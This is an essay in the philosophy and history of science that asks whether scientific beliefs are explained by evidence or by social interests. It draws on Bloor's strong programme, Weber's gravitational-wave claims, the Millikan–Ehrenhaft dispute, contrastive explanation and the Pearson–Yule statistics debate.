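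Newton-Smith's four conditions give the right answer about the pathologist. She may want the best theory, B may be better on the evidence, and she may be able to see that it is, but this did not move her. His later discussion of belief is less clear. He says that someone follows the dictates of reason when the reason she would offer does support her belief, and that showing this explains the belief. Read literally, this would count the pathologist as following reason. But he also speaks of discovering what a person's reasons were, which perhaps means the reasons that actually moved her, and a rationalist needs this stricter reading.

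The slave owner's bias is easier to detect because his reasons are poor. Anyone who compares his evidence with the standards he applies to horses can see that something besides the evidence influences his belief. The pathologist's argument for B would satisfy the strictest referee, so nobody could detect the landowner's influence by examining the argument.

Besides assessing the evidence, a rationalist must therefore claim that the pathologist's recognition of what the trials showed caused her belief or now sustains it. Philosophers call this relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it "basing". To establish it, the historian has to study her conduct as well as her arguments, including when she changed her mind, what she did with results the landowner disliked, and whether she was as demanding of the trials he welcomed. The six-month delay does not settle the matter.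 If her notebooks show that she spent those months trying to explain the trials away and finally gave up, the trials may have persuaded her after all, and the timing of the landowner's conversion may be a coincidence.

Her reasons for keeping B may also differ from her reasons for adopting it. Suppose the landowner dies, his heir favours A, and the pathologist stays with B because of the trials. The trials now sustain her belief, although they did not produce it. A historian should therefore explain her conversion differently from her refusal to follow the heir.

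Critics of the pathologist need a causal claim just as much, because Ylikoski distinguishes serving an interest from acting in pursuit of it. A colleague in the same laboratory might have accepted B the day she finished reading the trials, at some risk to her job, and won the landowner's approval only later. At the level of a whole field, a rationalist who shows that the published evidence for B was overwhelming by the sixth year has also met only the second of Newton-Smith's conditions.

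### Whether reasons are a different type of cause

A rationalist who makes causal claims is closer to Bloor than Lakatos or Laudan was. Bloor also changed his position in reply to critics, defending what Newton-Smith calls a weaker thesis, methodological symmetry. It allows investigators to evaluate the beliefs they study, but not to use that evaluation to decide what kind of explanation to give. A historian can satisfy this requirement and still find that the trials swayed the colleague and that the landowner swayed the pathologist. Whether these are causes of the same type is still in dispute.

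Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, is an unusual critic because she accepts Bloor and Barnes's relativism. She agrees that standards of good reasoning come from social interaction, as table manners do, and could have been different. But she denies that symmetry follows. Once people have adopted standards, she argues, they keep some beliefs and discard others because of them, and an explanation that leaves this out cannot show why a particular person believes what she does.

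One of Freedman's examples is a Jehovah's Witness who blames herself for having been raped by a man she met at a bar. Counselling and other survivors have made her aware of the view that she is in no way responsible. But her religion forbids drinking and flirting with men, and by her community's standards, self-blame seems to her the only rational explanation. Freedman does not endorse this conclusion, but she argues that the woman's standards are an essential part of the explanation, because the woman weighed two views and chose the one those standards favoured. In a simpler example, someone sees a bird on her windowsill and believes that it is there. The next day she considers whether she was awake and whether the light was good, and concludes that she was right. She holds the same belief on both days, but her standards help to cause it only on the second.

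Freedman then asks in what sense a commitment to such standards is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. Bloor and Barnes never set out a classification of causes. If all causes count as one type because they are all ultimately social, historians learn almost nothing from the symmetry principle. If the types are narrower, some rational and irrational beliefs will have causes of different types, and the principle is false. Freedman wants a classification fine enough to show the special role of standards, though she does not supply one. Unlike Laudan, she holds that every belief needs a causal explanation and that a belief's rationality is never enough to explain it.

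Her objection is strong against Bloor's original wording, which requires the same types of cause, but weaker against methodological symmetry, which restricts historians' use of their own evaluations and still lets them report the believer's. Mary Hesse makes a similar distinction in *Scientific Knowledge Socialized* (1988), edited by Hronszky, Feher and Dajka. She compares the sociologist to an anthropologist among physicists, who must learn the physicists' own rules of testing and argument. On her reading, supporters of the strong programme can accept that scientists adopt theories for technical and logical reasons. They add that scientists may be mistaken about their own motives, and that scientists' rules also have social causes.

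Hesse's examples also show that social historians use something like the rationalists' division in practice. Paul Forman argued that German physicists gave up strict causality after the First World War because of a hostile intellectual climate. To make this case, he had to argue that developments within physics did not explain the change. John Hendry replied with evidence that the quantum physicists were more isolated from that climate than Forman had allowed. Both men treated scientific reasons and social pressure as distinct, but they disagreed about how much each contributed to the change.

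Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. McMullin (1981), in *The Rational and the Social*, rejects both the presumption that scientists were rational by standard criteria and the Edinburgh group's unrestricted appeal to social factors. He separates epistemic from non-epistemic factors, and divides the epistemic ones into standard and non-standard. The inference from virtues to planets would presumably be epistemic but non-standard, while the landowner's favour is non-epistemic. Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, keeps a version of symmetry but asks sociologists to explain scientific rationality itself, as they might try to explain a country's unusually low crime rate. He treats explanations of good and bad reasoning as the same kind of thing, but holds that people still need to tell the good from the bad.

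Bloor could accept much of this and still deny that the rationalist has separated evidence from social causes. Freedman reports that Bloor considers epistemic factors to be social factors themselves. On that view, the colleague who followed the trials was also responding to a social cause, because her community had taught her what a controlled trial is and when to believe one.

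## Whether evidence is itself social

If Bloor is right that the colleague who followed the trials was responding to a social cause, a historian cannot separate evidence from social causes. His main support for this claim is finitism, the theory of word use he shares with Barnes.

### Finitism

Suppose a storm tears the net over one of the blight plots, a technician mends it two days later, and the plot sickens. Theory B has a failure to explain only if the researchers count this as a netted plot. Every plot they have called "netted" until now had an intact net all season, so their past usage fits both "covered all season" and "covered nearly all season". Since that usage doesn't settle the question, they have to decide.

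Finitists hold that all use of words is like this, because people learn a word or a rule from a limited number of cases and no new case is exactly like those. As Shahryari explains, the only standard for whether a new case is similar enough is what the community comes to accept. The idea derives from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004 and 1008. The numbers he has seen fit "add two", but they also fit "add two up to 1000 and four after that". A teacher will correct him, and on the finitist view the correction is right only because the rest of us write 1002 after 1000.

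People also learn from examples to say "This result supports that theory". Bloor therefore concludes that rational causes are "really nothing more than a species of social causes". He does not conclude that scientists lack good reasons or that all methods are equally good, and he does not think that agreement creates the things scientists study. Lõhkivi (2002) reports that when a critic asked about Marie Curie and radium, Bloor answered that Curie discovered the element in nature but constructed the concepts of radium and radioactivity. She drew on a French tradition in thermodynamics, while her British rivals thought in terms of particles.

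The philosopher Finn Collin (2022), in *Shahryari on Bloor and the Strong Program*, objects that the word "social" changes meaning between the programme's early case studies and its argument from finitism. In the case studies, social causes included class interests and the spirit of the age. In the argument from finitism, "social" means only that communal agreement fixes what counts as correct. Collin points out that this second claim is about correctness and implies nothing about what causes people to speak as they do. A community could agree on what "netted" means and then apply the word in the same way whoever was paying for the trials.

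Collin goes further and doubts that Wittgenstein could have accepted as much disagreement as sociologists find in science, because Wittgenstein thought words lose their meaning unless people mostly agree on how to use them. This objection seems less damaging, because blight researchers can agree about thousands of plots and still disagree about the one with the torn net.

### Shahryari's objection

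Bloor's conclusion also weakens his complaint that rationalists break the symmetry principle. If reasons are a kind of social cause, Shahryari argues, rationalists have been using one type of cause all along. A historian who attributes the success of theory B to the trials and the survival of theory A to pride would then be citing two social causes, which satisfies the principle. Bloor can call her account asymmetrical only if reasons and social causes differ in type, which he denies.

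Collin sees no contradiction, because Bloor may be describing his opponents' practice in their own terms. In *Returning to Bloor and the Strong Program* (2022), he compares Bloor to a biologist, who can say that a film crew is looking for Bigfoot without accepting that Bigfoot exists. Shahryari's *The Strong Program and Asymmetrical Explanation of the History of Science* (2022) had answered that Bloor accuses rationalists of letting their own verdicts shape their histories, a worse fault than misdescribing their explanations.

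Collin is probably right about the logic, but the practical difficulty remains. When the historian writes that the trials persuaded people, Bloor must say either that this is false, which he has to show case by case from the letters and notebooks, or that it is a social explanation under another name, in which case the history can stand.

Shahryari considers several ways to repair Bloor's position. One is that Bloor may have changed his mind and stopped regarding the two kinds of explanation as different, as some of his later writings suggest. But Bloor wrote a symmetrical history of a dispute between British and German experts over how aircraft wings produce lift. If he gave up the distinction, he could not object to a rival history in which the Germans had good reasons and the British had economic pressures and bad philosophy.

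Another repair treats reasons and social causes as two levels of explanation, with social causes underlying reasons. On this view, the rationalist's mistake is to stop at reasons for theory B, citing the trials, but go on to social causes for theory A. The complaint is fair, but she can meet it by asking how B's supporters came to trust netted plots, and still say that the trials persuaded them.

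Shahryari's last proposal is that reasons are only partly made up of social factors. This keeps the symmetry principle, since every belief would still have some social cause, and it allows reasons and social causes to differ. Bloor would then have to say what else reasons are made of. In the blight case, an obvious candidate is the condition of the plants. Once the community has decided what to call "healthy", it cannot also decide how many plots will turn out that way. A historian who accepts this can ask separately what the plants and the agreement contributed, which finitism seemed to rule out.

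### Criticism and the cost of error

In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino rejects the choice between the rational and the social. She argues that sociologists and their philosophical critics both wrongly assume that whatever is social is to that extent not rational. Bloor's group gives up this assumption by reinterpreting the rational as social, as Lõhkivi puts it, while Longino reinterprets social practices as rational. On her account, an observation becomes knowledge only after other people have had a chance to challenge it, because a lone observer rarely notices her own assumptions. Longino therefore requires a scientific community to have public places for criticism, members who respond to it, shared standards that critics can appeal to, and an equality of intellectual authority that wealth and political power do not override.

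For Longino, the insecticide company does harm if, say, it buys the main journal and soil theorists can no longer publish there, but not merely by being a social influence. Her account usefully describes how interests damage reasoning, but her distinction is not quite the one between evidence and interests. If the company paid every laboratory in the field, researchers might criticise each other freely for years without anyone questioning an assumption that suited their sponsor. This is partly why Longino wants communities to include people with different outlooks.

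The argument from inductive risk is a different argument that values mix with evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

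Let p be the probability of theory B given the evidence. Accepting B when it is false causes a loss of a, and rejecting it when it is true causes a loss of b. The expected loss is (1 − p)a from accepting B and pb from rejecting it, so accepting has the lower expected loss when p is greater than a/(a + b). Suppose growers would waste 1 million on nets if they wrongly accepted B, but lose a harvest worth 9 million if they wrongly rejected it. They should act on B once p passes 0.1. Wardens of a nature reserve, who would have to spray rare insects if they accepted B, might face the reverse ratio of losses and wait until p passes 0.9. If p is 0.6, the growers accept B and the wardens do not, though neither has misread the trials.

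Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report p and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports p has already accepted a claim about what p is. Heather Douglas later added that such decisions arise long before the final report. Her 2000 article discussed a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. Whether a pathologist classifies a doubtful slide as showing a tumour can depend on whether they are more worried about missing a poison or about causing needless regulation, and these choices shape the data from which p is calculated.

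In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas limits the influence of values by distinguishing two roles for them. In the indirect role, values help to decide how much evidence is enough. In the direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice. Douglas permits the direct role when scientists choose a topic or refuse to use a cruel method, but not when they decide what the evidence shows. The wardens may therefore ask for better trials because they care about insects, but they may not count that concern as evidence against B.

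This restores a distinction that a historian can sometimes use, because the two roles affect how people respond to new evidence. If a value only sets the threshold, enough further evidence will meet it, and the wardens should agree with the growers once p reaches 0.95. If a value is taking the place of evidence, more trials will make no difference. The historian can therefore look at what people did as results accumulated. She should also look for any threshold they named in advance, since someone who raises the standard after each unwelcome trial can appear cautious indefinitely.

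But Douglas's distinction does not match the one between evidence and interests either. The company sells insecticide whether B is true or merely accepted, so it loses almost nothing if B is accepted by mistake. One of its scientists might therefore accept B when p is 0.02. She has not treated profit as evidence, but an interest-based explanation of her verdict is plainly correct. To see this, the historian has to ask whose losses were considered in setting the threshold, as well as what role they played.

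### Weber's gravitational waves

The best-known test of these ideas comes from physics. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which should make solid objects vibrate very slightly. In the 1960s, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and fitted it with crystals that turned vibrations into an electrical signal. Many other things make a bar vibrate, so he ran two bars far apart and looked for signal peaks that occurred in both at once. In 1969 he reported about seven a day. According to Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), Weber's detection rate was about a thousand times the rate calculated from Einstein's theory. Six other experiments found nothing, and by 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim.

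The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists during the dispute, argued that the six failures could not have settled it alone. He wrote in *The Seven Sexes* (1975) that experimenting is a skill, and that the only direct measure of a skill is getting the right result. When a second group fails to find an effect, the first can say the second did the experiment badly. In *Changing Order* (1985) he called this the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to learn whether detectable waves reach the earth, but they can't tell whether a detector is good without knowing whether it should be detecting waves. Collins contrasted this with a type of laser that was very hard to build. Everyone agreed that a working one would vaporise concrete, so nobody doubted which lasers worked.

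The interviews gave Collins some support. Weber found fault with all six experiments, and his critics found fault with five. When asked why they trusted one group over another, physicists mentioned the groups' honesty in earlier joint work, their past failures, the prestige of their universities and even their nationality. Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could establish whose results were valid. Feiten replies in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that people may use non-scientific criteria even when scientific ones are available.

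In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981) Collins explained how the dispute over Weber's gravitational-wave claims ended. A null result could mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill, and most groups had reported theirs cautiously. The physicist Richard Garwin then stated flatly in print that Weber was wrong, and others followed. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper would have "sunk without trace".

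Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, thinks Weber's critics had better evidence. They exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. They calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy and checking that these showed up. Weber's procedure missed such pulses. Weber processed his signals with a nonlinear algorithm and his critics preferred a linear one, but they still found nothing when they ran his algorithm on their own data. In *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Franklin lists several faults in Weber's analysis. A programming error had produced false coincidences between his bars. He had reported coincidences between two detectors using data recorded four hours apart. His critics also suspected him of adjusting the threshold for counting a peak as a signal until he got the best result. Garwin and a colleague showed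 by computer simulation that this could produce a signal out of noise.

Collins replies that calibrating with an artificial pulse works only if the bar responds to the pulse in the same way as to a gravitational wave. One physicist objected that a pulse applied to one end of the bar is unlike a wave acting on the whole of it. Weber granted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses, but he argued that the real waves must come in longer bursts than people supposed, because his own algorithm found more signals in the real data. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept this kind of calibration.

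He is right that no single test forced the verdict, but Weber's defenses became harder to combine. They required the waves to be long, but the physicist Ronald Drever had looked for long pulses and found none. They also required the nonlinear algorithm to detect the waves, which it failed to do when Weber's critics used it. The four-hour mistake is outside the regress, because someone who knows nothing about gravitational waves can still see that records made four hours apart cannot show two detectors responding at the same moment.

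Nora Mills Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, defends calibration in general on similar grounds. Experimenters calibrate with a signal other than the one they are looking for, relying on provisional assumptions that they can later revise. She also discusses a dispute from the 1660s that looks like a regress. Christiaan Huygens found that a column of water, once purged of air, stayed up inside his air pump when it should have fallen. He thought this showed that the pump was good, while Robert Boyle thought it showed that the pump leaked. Huygens travelled to London in 1663, and within about a week Robert Hooke had produced the effect there. Boyle was still not satisfied, because the pump had no gauge to show how much air remained, and he wanted a measure of the pump that did not depend on the disputed effect.

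Franklin's list shows that physicists had good grounds for rejecting Weber, but not that they rejected him because of those grounds, which is the causal claim Newton-Smith requires of a rationalist. Franklin worked largely from publications, where scientists give the reasons they can defend, while Collins relied on interviews, where they also admit to other influences. Kinzel argues in *Pluralism in Historiography* that rival histories of this kind are hard to judge, because the criteria both sides accept are often too weak to decide between them, and the stronger criteria tend to presuppose one side's view of science.

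Franklin and Collins have since moved closer to agreement. Collins denies that he ever called Weber's critics irrational. In a joint 2016 paper, the two agree that the acceptance of a scientific result has a social component, and they say they still disagree about historical method and about what particular physicists intended.

In 1976 Weber published a detailed defence, with data meant to show that his signal persisted over a wide range of thresholds. Franklin found that nobody tried to answer it. Two German physicists, however, published a further null result in 1978, from an experiment built to resemble Weber's as closely as possible. No scientific community can keep answering one person indefinitely, but by Longino's standards the field responded well to criticism until about 1975 and less well afterwards.

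### Social and interested

The reasons Collins collected in his interviews are nearly all social, but hardly any of them concern what the speaker stood to gain. A physicist who distrusted a group because of its past failures was using evidence of a sort, since careless people tend to stay careless. A physicist who distrusted a group because of its nationality was not using evidence, but he may not have expected to gain anything from his distrust either. Such prejudice is neither evidence nor interest in the narrower sense. So a historian who shows that something besides evidence influenced a verdict has not yet shown that an interest did.

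Standards of evidence can be social in the same harmless way. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps on a graph, and their informal custom was to take a bump seriously if it rose three standard deviations above the background. Chance alone has a 0.27% probability of producing a bump that size at any one point on a graph. Franklin reports that physicists moved to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%, when someone pointed out how many graphs the field was plotting each year. Among 10,000 points, chance would produce about 27 bumps that met the old threshold and less than one that met the new one. The rule was a convention, and a finitist would add that physicists still had to agree on what counted as background. But the change made a discovery harder for everyone to announce and favoured no particular theory.

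Some sociologists also offer interest-based explanations in the narrower sense, which could be false. Andrew Pickering, for example, wrote that particle physicists accepted weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles, because they "could see how to ply their trade more profitably" if the currents were real. Franklin objects that overthrowing an accepted theory sometimes creates more work for physicists than keeping it, so an interest in future work does not always favour the same side. Finitism cannot support Pickering's claim, which needs evidence about what these physicists wanted and what they would have done if they had expected less work from the currents.

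The wording of a standard reveals little about why people adopted it. Suppose the blight researchers count a plot as netted only if its net stayed whole all season. Both camps may have agreed to this rule in the spring, before anyone knew which plots would sicken. Or the company may have proposed it in the autumn, after learning that the only netted plot to fail was the one with the torn net. The same rule is a product of agreement in both cases, but only in the second did someone choose it for gain. It may also benefit people who had no part in choosing it, such as large laboratories that can afford to replace their nets. To tell these cases apart, the historian needs the minutes of the meeting and the date on which the plot sickened.

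## Asking what made the difference

If the plot with the torn net had stayed healthy, the company would have had no reason to exclude it, but researchers who had agreed on the rule in the spring would have excluded it anyway. The minutes and the date help the historian work out what each party would have done in that case. Ylikoski builds a theory of explanation on comparisons of this kind. On his view, evidence and interests can both cause a scientific change. A historian can often separate them if she says precisely what she wants to explain and then asks what made the difference.

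### The outcome and its alternative

Ylikoski introduces the idea with a joke about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A prison priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed them rather than, say, grocery stores. Similarly, the philosopher Khalifa points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than biology.

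A contrastive explanation is an explanation of why one thing happened rather than a stated alternative. Ylikoski writes f [c] for what needs explaining, where f is what happened and c is an alternative that could not have happened together with it. A factor a explains f [c] if it meets two requirements:

1. a belongs to the causal process that led to f.
2. Some mechanism ensures that f happens instead of c because of a.

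He calls the model counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened if things had been different. If a explains f [c], then a suitable change in a would have produced c.

Suppose a blight laboratory with company grants moved to insect work in the second year instead of staying with soil, while a similar laboratory nearby, whose charter forbade company money, stayed with soil. This suggests that the first laboratory would also have stayed with soil without the grants. The grants may have mattered because its director had two assistants to pay and could find money only for insect work. Suppose also that in the fourth year the first laboratory's members accepted theory B instead of continuing to doubt it. If the other laboratory accepted B in the same month, just after the netting results came out, then the grants did not make this difference and the results probably did. The explanation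 of the first contrast is interest-based and the explanation of the second is evidence-based, and the two are compatible.

Evidence and interest can even explain different aspects of a single announcement. Ylikoski notes that scientists can always wait and see, so a historian can ask why a scientist took a public position when she did. The trials may explain why she endorsed B rather than A, while a grant deadline may explain why she did so in March rather than after another season of trials.

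The second requirement excludes factors that merely accompany a change. Light from distant stars is shifted towards the red, and without this shift we would conclude that the universe was not expanding, but the shift is a sign of the expansion, not its cause. The grants might also be only a sign of the change if the company offered them only after noticing that the field was already turning to insects. The requirement also excludes empty explanations, like that of Molière's doctor, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. "He accepted B because he had an interest in B" is not much better until someone describes how the interest led him to accept B. Ylikoski admits that he cannot give a general definition of a mechanism and instead offers examples, from float valves to a person's reasoning about how to reach a goal.

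A contrastive explanation is less demanding than a complete one. Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a few of them. Suppose John has paresis and his brother, who never had syphilis, does not. Syphilis explains why John developed paresis and his brother did not, although nobody can explain why John developed it when most people with untreated syphilis do not. Historians are often in this position. They may be able to explain why a funded laboratory began studying insects when its unfunded neighbour did not, without knowing why a second funded laboratory refused to.

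According to *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* (2022), people often confuse a kind of contrast that is essential to explaining with another that may only be useful as a method. In Ylikoski's model, the essential contrast is between John ill and John well. John's brother is a convenient guide to what would have happened to John without syphilis, and the unfunded laboratory is the same sort of guide.

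The model also removes part of the disagreement between rationalists and the strong programme. Ylikoski observes that in everyday life people usually want explanations of what is abnormal or unexpected, while scientists also want to explain the normal case. Laudan's rule treats reasonable belief as the normal case, so he wants to know why someone ignored the trials rather than following them, while Bloor also wants to know why someone followed them rather than ignoring them. Both questions are legitimate, and their answers do not compete.

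### Millikan and Ehrenhaft

The best-known argument about contrasts in the history of science concerns the charge of the electron. Physics Today's *Remembering the oil drop experiment* describes how the American physicist Robert Millikan took up a problem that he remembered "everyone was interested in" solving. By 1908 he and a graduate student, Louis Begeman, had rebuilt an experiment that the British scientist Harold Wilson had performed five years earlier. Millikan later watched single drops of oil fall under gravity between two metal plates and rise when he switched on an electric field, and he calculated each drop's charge from the two speeds. The charges were whole-number multiples of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and he concluded that charge comes in indivisible units. In Vienna, Felix Ehrenhaft made similar measurements, mostly on finer particles of metal. He reported charges smaller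 than Millikan's unit and attributed them to "subelectrons". After a bitter dispute, physicists sided with Millikan.

Bloor accepts that Millikan was basically right and that electrons helped to cause Millikan's belief in them. But electrons also acted on Ehrenhaft's instruments, so they helped to cause his disbelief. Kusch quotes Bloor's conclusion that "the electron 'itself' drops out of the story", because it is common to both men and the sociologist wants to know why they differed. Ylikoski describes this as typical of the strong programme, which reasons that everybody shares the same reality, so reality does not explain why people disagree, and social causes are a more promising place to look.

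Tim Lewens replied in 2005 with an imaginary case, which Kusch recounts. Bigfoot is hiding in a cave. Jim goes in and sees him, while John sleeps outside. Jim now believes that Bigfoot is in the cave and John does not, and nobody could explain this difference without mentioning Bigfoot. Lewens thinks that scientific communities, too, often disagree because they have come into contact with different parts of the world.

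The creature in the cave is part of the explanation of why Jim came to believe in Bigfoot and John did not. A defender of Bloor might say that the men differ only in that Jim went in and John did not. But if the cave had been empty, Jim would not have come to believe in Bigfoot by going in, so that difference would not have affected what the men believed.

The same thing can happen in experiments. Suppose two laboratories study blight in the same valley, among the same insects. One covers its plots with fine nets, the other with coarse nets that insects can crawl through. Only the first finds that netted plots stay healthy, and only the first accepts theory B. The insects are common to both laboratories, but a historian who leaves them out cannot explain why the mesh size mattered.

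Nick Tosh argues that differences between Millikan's and Ehrenhaft's experiments help to explain why only Millikan came to believe in electrons, but only if we assume that electrons exist and have roughly the charge Millikan gave them. More generally, he argues that a fact can sometimes help to explain why someone believes it, but a false belief can't be explained this way because there is no corresponding fact. His example is J. J. Thomson, who believed that the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass was about 10¹¹ coulombs per kilogram. The actual ratio is 1.76 × 10¹¹, and most people would expect it to help explain Thomson's figure. Tosh concludes that nobody can consistently accept both the strong programme and the existence of scientific knowledge.

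The fact need not come before the belief. If someone knows today that it will rain tomorrow, the present state of the atmosphere causes both the belief and the rain. The philosopher Ian Hacking had objected that nobody would list the truth of the Big Bang theory among a cosmologist's reasons for accepting it. Tosh agrees, but replies that the objection concerns justification. The Big Bang may still help explain how the cosmologist came to believe in it.

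Tosh's argument works well against the claim that the electron always drops out, but less well against the symmetry principle. Researchers in the laboratory with the coarse nets see the plants in their netted plots sicken and conclude that insects are harmless. Insects caused this false belief too, by crawling through the nets. Bloor's symmetry tenet requires only that the same type of cause explain true and false beliefs, and here the behaviour of insects around plants explains both, although only the true belief is about what caused it.

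Tosh also does not object to historians leaving modern science out of their accounts. In *Science, truth and history, Part I*, he says that writing from the point of view of the people involved is defensible on aesthetic and educational grounds, but he rejects the claim that relativism about knowledge justifies it.

In 2010 Jeff Kochan defended the strong programme in *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*. Tosh and Lewens had accused Bloor of restricting the contrasts that historians may explain. Kochan replies that their own scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories truly describe a world independent of us, restricts historians more. According to Kusch, Kochan thinks that a historian cannot rely on a claim to explain that same claim. She may not, for example, cite electrons to explain how people came to believe in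 them. When Bloor says that electrons acted on both men, Kochan takes "electrons" to mean whatever natural causes produced their data, which the two men could interpret differently. Nor would he cite Bigfoot to explain why Jim thought he was seeing Bigfoot.

Kochan's rule makes sense if the historian's only reason to believe in electrons is Millikan's experiment, because she would then be using his conclusion to explain how he reached it. But physicists have since measured the electron's charge by methods that involve no oil drops, so she can use the modern value to explain what happened in Millikan's apparatus without arguing in a circle. The rule would also be hard to apply to science as a whole. Kusch observes that sociologists who study this dispute talk freely about atoms, electric currents and gravitation, and treat only the disputed claim as a topic.

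Kusch tries to reconcile the two sides. He quotes Barnes and Bloor, who wrote in 1982 that sociologists must allow for "any differential exposure to reality". Lewens treats this as a concession, but Kusch reads it as part of their position. On his reading, Bigfoot stays in the explanation whenever one man has looked and the other has not. Kusch then changes the example so that Jim and John have both searched the region and neither has seen Bigfoot. They have examined the same droppings, which Jim attributes to Bigfoot and John explains in some other way. Even if Bigfoot did leave the droppings, that does not explain why they disagree.

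Kusch thinks Millikan and Ehrenhaft were in this second situation. They shared their data and even recalculated each other's results, but interpreted the figures in light of different background beliefs and research traditions. Kusch says that if Millikan had owned a device that trapped electrons and Ehrenhaft had not, an explanation of their disagreement could not have left out the electron.

Kusch and Tosh therefore disagree mainly about what separated the two physicists, and each seems to be right about part of it. One question is why Millikan's measurements came out as whole-number multiples of a single charge while Ehrenhaft's did not. They used different particles, and the calculated charge depends on a particle's size and density, which are harder to judge for a fine speck of metal than for a drop of oil. To explain how this affected the results, a historian needs the actual charge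 of the electron, just as she needs the insects to explain why the mesh mattered. Another question is why the two men drew opposite conclusions from the same list of figures. The electron's charge does not help explain this, so the answer has to come from what each man brought to the figures. Presuppositions are a main theme of Holton's (1978) chapter on the dispute, in *The scientific imagination*. They could affect the conclusions because an experimenter had to decide which runs had gone wrong. Millikan's notebooks record more drops than the 58 he published in 1913.

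Background beliefs and research traditions are social causes in Bloor's sense, but they are not interests in the narrower sense. A physicist who already thinks that matter is made of atoms may expect charge to come in units whether or not he stands to gain from it. A historian who suspects that status or career mattered needs a further contrast, such as why Ehrenhaft kept defending subelectrons long after most physicists had lost interest in them, instead of turning to something else. She would then have to find out what he hoped to gain by continuing.

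The master's thesis *Contrastive evaluation of explanations in studies of scientific knowledge* proposes a symmetry requirement of this kind, called "contrastive symmetry". Instead of requiring the same types of cause, it would have historians judge an explanation by how well it fits the context of the question. Historians would then include the electron when explaining the measurements, but not when explaining how the men read a shared list.

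### Pearson and Yule

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives an interest-based explanation of a dispute between the statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule. In the early twentieth century, they disagreed about how to measure the association between two characteristics when the data only show which category each person belongs to. Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, was a committed supporter of eugenics, the movement that sought to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Yule learned statistics as Pearson's assistant but took no part in eugenic research.

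For measurements such as height, statisticians already had the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It was less clear what to do with categories such as "quick" and "slow". Suppose that teachers classify 200 pairs of brothers, with these invented results:

| | Younger brother quick | Younger brother slow |
|---|---|---|
| Elder brother quick | a = 70 | b = 30 |
| Elder brother slow | c = 30 | d = 70 |

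Pearson assumed that every boy has some degree of quickness on a continuous scale, and that teachers call him quick if he is above a certain point. He also assumed that the degrees for elder and younger brothers together follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. He then worked out what correlation r between these hidden degrees would produce the observed counts. When both dividing points lie in the middle of the scale, the proportion of pairs in which both brothers are quick equals 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Here the proportion is 70/200, or 0.35, so r = sin(0.2π), which is about 0.59. Statisticians call this correlation the tetrachoric coefficient.

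Yule's best-known measure, Q, assumes no hidden scale. It equals (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), which is 0 when the characteristics are unrelated. For this table, Q is 4,000/5,800, or about 0.69. Yule thought that more than one measure could be reasonable. Another of his coefficients uses the square roots of ad and bc in the same formula, and gives 0.40 for the same boys.

Yule objected that many categories have no scale behind them. People who have died of smallpox, for example, are all equally dead. Pearson's side objected that Q can change when someone moves the line between two categories, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. No one could test Pearson's assumption with the four counts alone, because he could always choose the two dividing points and the correlation to fit them exactly. Classifying the boys into three or more grades would have allowed a test.

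MacKenzie wants to explain why Pearson insisted on a measure comparable with ordinary correlations when Yule was content with a looser set of measures. In Ylikoski's reconstruction, MacKenzie's answer is that eugenics gave Pearson a practical need for such a measure. If the correlation between brothers was about 0.5 for both height and ability, Pearson could argue that heredity was equally strong in each, as he did in a 1903 lecture. He could not make that comparison with Yule's Q. Yule had no such research programme, so he did not need a comparable measure.

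Eugenics influenced Pearson's statistics through his own practical reasoning. His distant goal was social and political, and he broke it down into nearer goals, one of which was a comparable measure of association. MacKenzie claims that without his commitment to eugenics, Pearson would have chosen different research topics and so would not have developed the statistical methods he did. MacKenzie does not claim that eugenics dictated Pearson's calculations or made him careless, and in Ylikoski's account Pearson showed great effort and scientific integrity.

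Nobody can observe what Pearson would have done without eugenics, so MacKenzie relies on comparisons. Yule is a good one because he had learned much of the same mathematics from Pearson. But Pearson had built much of his reputation on the theory of correlation, which gave him a professional reason to extend it to new kinds of data, and this might also explain why he and Yule differed. Comparing Pearson with himself at another time avoids part of this problem. MacKenzie found that Pearson's interest in measures of association diminished when his practical concerns shifted. He was still invested in correlation then, so this is some evidence that the practical concerns made the difference. The evidence would be stronger if other eugenicists without that investment had wanted the same kind of measure. Ylikoski considers MacKenzie's pattern of explanation sensible, but he does not judge whether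 the historical evidence supports it.

MacKenzie also explains why the dispute lasted. Pearson and Yule understood each other's position, but they continued to disagree because they wanted their measures to serve different purposes.

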